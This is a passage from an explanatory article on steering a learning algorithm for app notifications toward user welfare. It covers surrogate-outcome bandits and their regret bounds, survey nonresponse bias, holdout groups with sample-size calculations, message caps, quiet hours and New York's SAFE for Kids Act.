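5. It raises the weights of policies that do well on the corrected outcomes and lowers the others. It can also use the new measurement to improve its predictions.

The fourth step uses *inverse probability weighting*, which divides each measured error by the probability of measuring it. Suppose Marta taps a streak warning and the learner predicts a score of 0.7, but her true score is 0.4. If the probability of measuring, ρ, is 0.1, nine times out of ten the learner doesn't measure her score and records 0.7. One time in ten it measures the score and records 0.7 + 10 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.3. The average is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−2.3) = 0.4, her true score. A bad prediction therefore makes the learner's estimates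 noisier but doesn't bias them towards the tap.

Seeing the surrogate first can save measurements. If Marta's phone reports that it never displayed the message, there is no point in asking her about it. Lee and Kosorok construct a case in which the surrogate shows whether the outcome will be informative, but not which action is better. A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to measure can keep its total expected regret to at most 0.5, however long it runs. A learner that must decide beforehand has a worst-case expected regret of at least T/(8B), where T is the number of decisions and B the number of measured outcomes. For the course, this lower bound is 12.5.

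With K actions and N candidate policies, the method's regret against the best candidate is at most of order

√(KT log N) · (1 + √(T/B)),

apart from further logarithmic factors. This is regret in the true outcome, not in taps. For a million decisions, the last factor is 11 with 10,000 measured outcomes, 3 with 250,000 and 2 if the learner measures everything. Measuring 1% of outcomes instead of all of them therefore makes the bound 5.5 times as large.

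When B is much smaller than T, the bound on regret per message is roughly √(K log N / B), which doesn't depend on the number of messages. The course can therefore lower this bound only by measuring more outcomes, not by sending more messages. Lee and Kosorok also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the factor √(T/B), apart from logarithmic terms.

With five actions, 100 candidate policies and 10,000 measurements, √(K log N / B) is about 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Messages may well differ by less than that in how glad users are to get them. If so, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner finds the best policy, though it still might.

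In tests on artificial data with 100,000 decisions and 3,000 measurements, the method had substantially lower regret than four simpler ones. Two of these each used only one of the two considerations in the third step, another used neither, and the last made all its measurements at the start.

Lee and Kosorok also used KuaiRec, a dataset of users' responses to short videos, where the learner chose one of five videos 22,417 times. The surrogate was whether the user played the video for more than seven seconds, and the "true" outcome was the share of the video they watched. With a budget to measure 4–8% of outcomes, the full method most clearly outperformed a version that ignored the surrogate when deciding what to measure. With a 2% budget, an initial phase in which the learner measures every outcome used 77% of the budget. With the largest budgets, up to 24%, both versions had enough data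 and the difference was small. The share watched is still a measure of engagement, so this experiment tests how well the method uses its budget, not whether it improves welfare.

### When unhappy users don't answer

The correction works only if the users whose outcomes are measured are as happy, on average, as other users with the same recorded data. A survey can easily break this condition because the operator chooses whom to ask but can't control who answers.

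Suppose the course asks 1,000 randomly chosen users about the evening push, and 600 are glad of it and 400 are not. If 30% of the glad users answer and 10% of the others do, the course gets 180 positive and 40 negative answers, which gives an estimate that 82% of users are glad of the push. Weighting every answer by the overall response rate gives the same 82%. If 70% of users are glad of the morning email, and all users are equally likely to answer the survey about it, the learner will rank the push above the email, although only 60% are glad of the push. More surveys with the same response rates would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the estimates without correcting the ranking.

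Nonresponse biases a survey's average by the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the difference between their average and that of the people who do. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) notes that surveys are more vulnerable when response rates are low or the two groups differ more. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) provides some evidence of this bias in practice, finding that ratings of a customer chat service were too favourable, partly because many customers left no rating.

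The usual remedy is to predict who will answer. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate the probability that a TikTok user submits a survey answer, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability. The number of surveys the user had submitted before was one of the most important inputs. After TikTok launched its survey-based ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The weighting helps if the records capture how people who rarely answer differ from frequent respondents, but not if two users look the same in the records and one skips the survey because the message annoyed her.

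The timing of a survey can also exclude unhappy users. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so people who immediately swipe away a long video never see it. A course that asked about a message only after a tap would likewise miss everyone who didn't tap.

A more reliable remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. In the example, 780 people ignored the survey. The course could pick 78 of them and offer enough money that they all reply. If 42 say they are glad of the push, each of them represents ten people, and the estimate becomes 180 + 420 = 600 out of 1,000, which is correct. Each answer is expensive, though, and some people may answer more favourably because the company is paying them.

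The Audited Surrogate Bandit also assumes that measuring an outcome doesn't affect users, but a survey can irritate people or make them think. Marta might switch off streak warnings just after saying in a survey that she dislikes them. That may be good for her, but such changes gradually make surveyed users different from the rest.

### A holdout group that also gets the survey

To find out whether users would be better off without the whole system, an operator can permanently exclude a random group from its optional messages and regularly ask both groups the same questions about their well-being. Surveys about individual messages don't measure this overall effect. Notices such as a changed lesson time should still go to everybody. The operator can use the results to decide whether to keep the system or send fewer messages, but not to identify which messages are harmful.

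The sample has to be large because the effects are probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

answers. The table also shows how many people the operator would have to ask if one in ten answered.

| Difference to detect | Answers per group | People asked per group |
|---|---|---|
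| 0.10 SD | about 1,600 | about 16,000 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
| 0.02 SD | about 39,000 | about 390,000 |

The earlier experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram found effects of around 0.05 SD, so that is a reasonable effect size to look for in a major app. Messages from a single language course probably have a smaller effect. At Kuaishou's response rate of under 2%, getting 6,300 answers per group would require sending at least 315,000 surveys to each group.

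An operator can reduce these sample sizes. If it has far more answers from people who get messages than from the holdout group, it needs only about 3,100 holdout answers to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. It can also survey the same people before and after the experiment. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample by 36%, to about 4,000 per group when the groups are equal in size.

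A larger sample doesn't correct for nonresponse. Suppose 10% of each group answers, and that respondents are happier than non-respondents by 0.50 SD in the holdout group and by 0.55 SD in the group that gets messages. The survey then overstates the system's benefit by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 SD, almost as much as the effect it is meant to detect. To keep this error small, the operator should survey both groups in the same way and include people who have since deleted the app. It should not send the survey by push notification, which would miss everyone who has switched notifications off.

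Permanently excluding people denies messages to some who would have welcomed them, but a short exclusion could miss slow changes like those in Facebook's year-long experiment with fewer notifications. The operator should also keep adding a random share of new users to the holdout group, or it will end up studying people who joined years ago.

### Checking the ranking again

A holdout group tests the system as a whole, while choosing a minimum share of messages at random lets the operator compare the message options. To compare them on welfare, and not only on retention as before, the course would have to survey the people assigned options at random and include sending no message as an option. It should also keep each person on one option for several weeks, since a single push notification is unlikely to measurably change how someone feels about their week.

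The operator can then repeat Thumbtack's check for each message, using survey answers instead of conversions, to see whether messages that get more taps also leave users better off. Sampling error can easily put two messages in the wrong order. If their true effects differ by 0.05 SD, this happens 36% of the time with 100 answers for each message, 13% with 1,000, and less than 1% with 6,300.

Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack treat a clearly negative correlation between the rankings as a reason to stop, and any other result only as permission to run a live test. The same caution makes sense for welfare, though repeated checks can raise false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. An operator could confirm each alarm on fresh data before changing the reward.

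The course could also use these results to choose which proxy the learner uses. *An Online Meta-Level Adaptive Design Framework with Targeted Learning Inference* (Zhang, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for experiments in which several early signals could guide the choice of treatment. While the experiment runs, the method estimates how participants would have done on the final outcome if each signal had guided their treatment, and switches to the signal with the best estimate. The course could compare taps, lessons in the first week and satisfaction after a month. Taps come in soonest, but the later signals may better identify the messages that help people. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. It also still needs data on the final outcome, and if that outcome is retention, it will find the best proxy for retention rather than for welfare.

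### Limits that hold whatever the reward

All these checks take time and can give the wrong answer. A limit that the learner can't change protects users in the meantime. If a message can lower a user's welfare by at most h, a cap of m messages a day limits the loss to mh a day, whatever the learner maximises. In the earlier example, each evening push lowered the user's welfare by 0.01 units. Ten a day would lower it by 0.1, and a cap of one a day would limit the loss to 0.01.

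A cap doesn't limit the harm from any single message, such as one that reveals a medical appointment on the lock screen. It also doesn't improve the choice of message. Marta missed the notice about her lesson under a cap of one message a day. The operator can prevent this by exempting such notices from the cap, as long as staff decide which messages qualify. If the learning algorithm decided, it could exempt whichever messages got the most taps.

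Capping messages may do a company little harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that raising Twitter's daily limit brought in few extra daily users, even when the system sent everything it could. A somewhat lower limit might also have lost few daily users, but the test didn't include one.

Quiet hours limit when messages arrive, and whether they help depends on how many people want a message during those hours. Suppose a message at 2 AM is worth 4 points to someone who wants it and −1 point to anyone else. If 5% of recipients want it, blocking it leaves recipients better off by an average of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 points. If it is a notice that an early flight has been cancelled, perhaps 90% would want it, and blocking it leaves recipients worse off by an average of 3.5 points. Most other messages lose little value by waiting until morning.

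From 25 January 2027, platforms covered by New York's SAFE for Kids Act may not send notifications to users under 18 between midnight and 6 AM without verifiable parental consent. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in June 2024 and the state released the detailed rules on 28 July 2026. Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* (2026) says that if parents refuse consent, a platform must still offer the child its content, but without the personalised feed. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* adds that the hours follow Eastern time and that the attorney general can take violators to court only after 24 July 2027.

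The law covers far fewer systems than the problem affects. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) explains that the law applies to platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds of content that other users have shared or created. It exempts most platforms with fewer than five million monthly users. It does not cover a language course or a shop without such a feed, and its quiet hours do not apply to adults. Even on a covered platform, a learning algorithm can still send a child a notification at 11.55 PM, and will do so if that time gets the most taps of the hours still allowed.

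Limits that users set can fit individual lives better than a fixed rule. For example, a nurse on night shifts may want her reminders at 3 AM. Such limits also give the operator direct evidence of what users want on reflection, if it asks at a calm moment rather than during a streak. But people rarely change their notification settings, so a limit hidden in a menu protects few of them. The course could instead ask everyone on the first day how many reminders they want a week and how late, then ask again a month later, when they know what the messages are like. Marta could then allow three reminders a week, none after 9 PM, and still be told at any hour that her lesson has moved.
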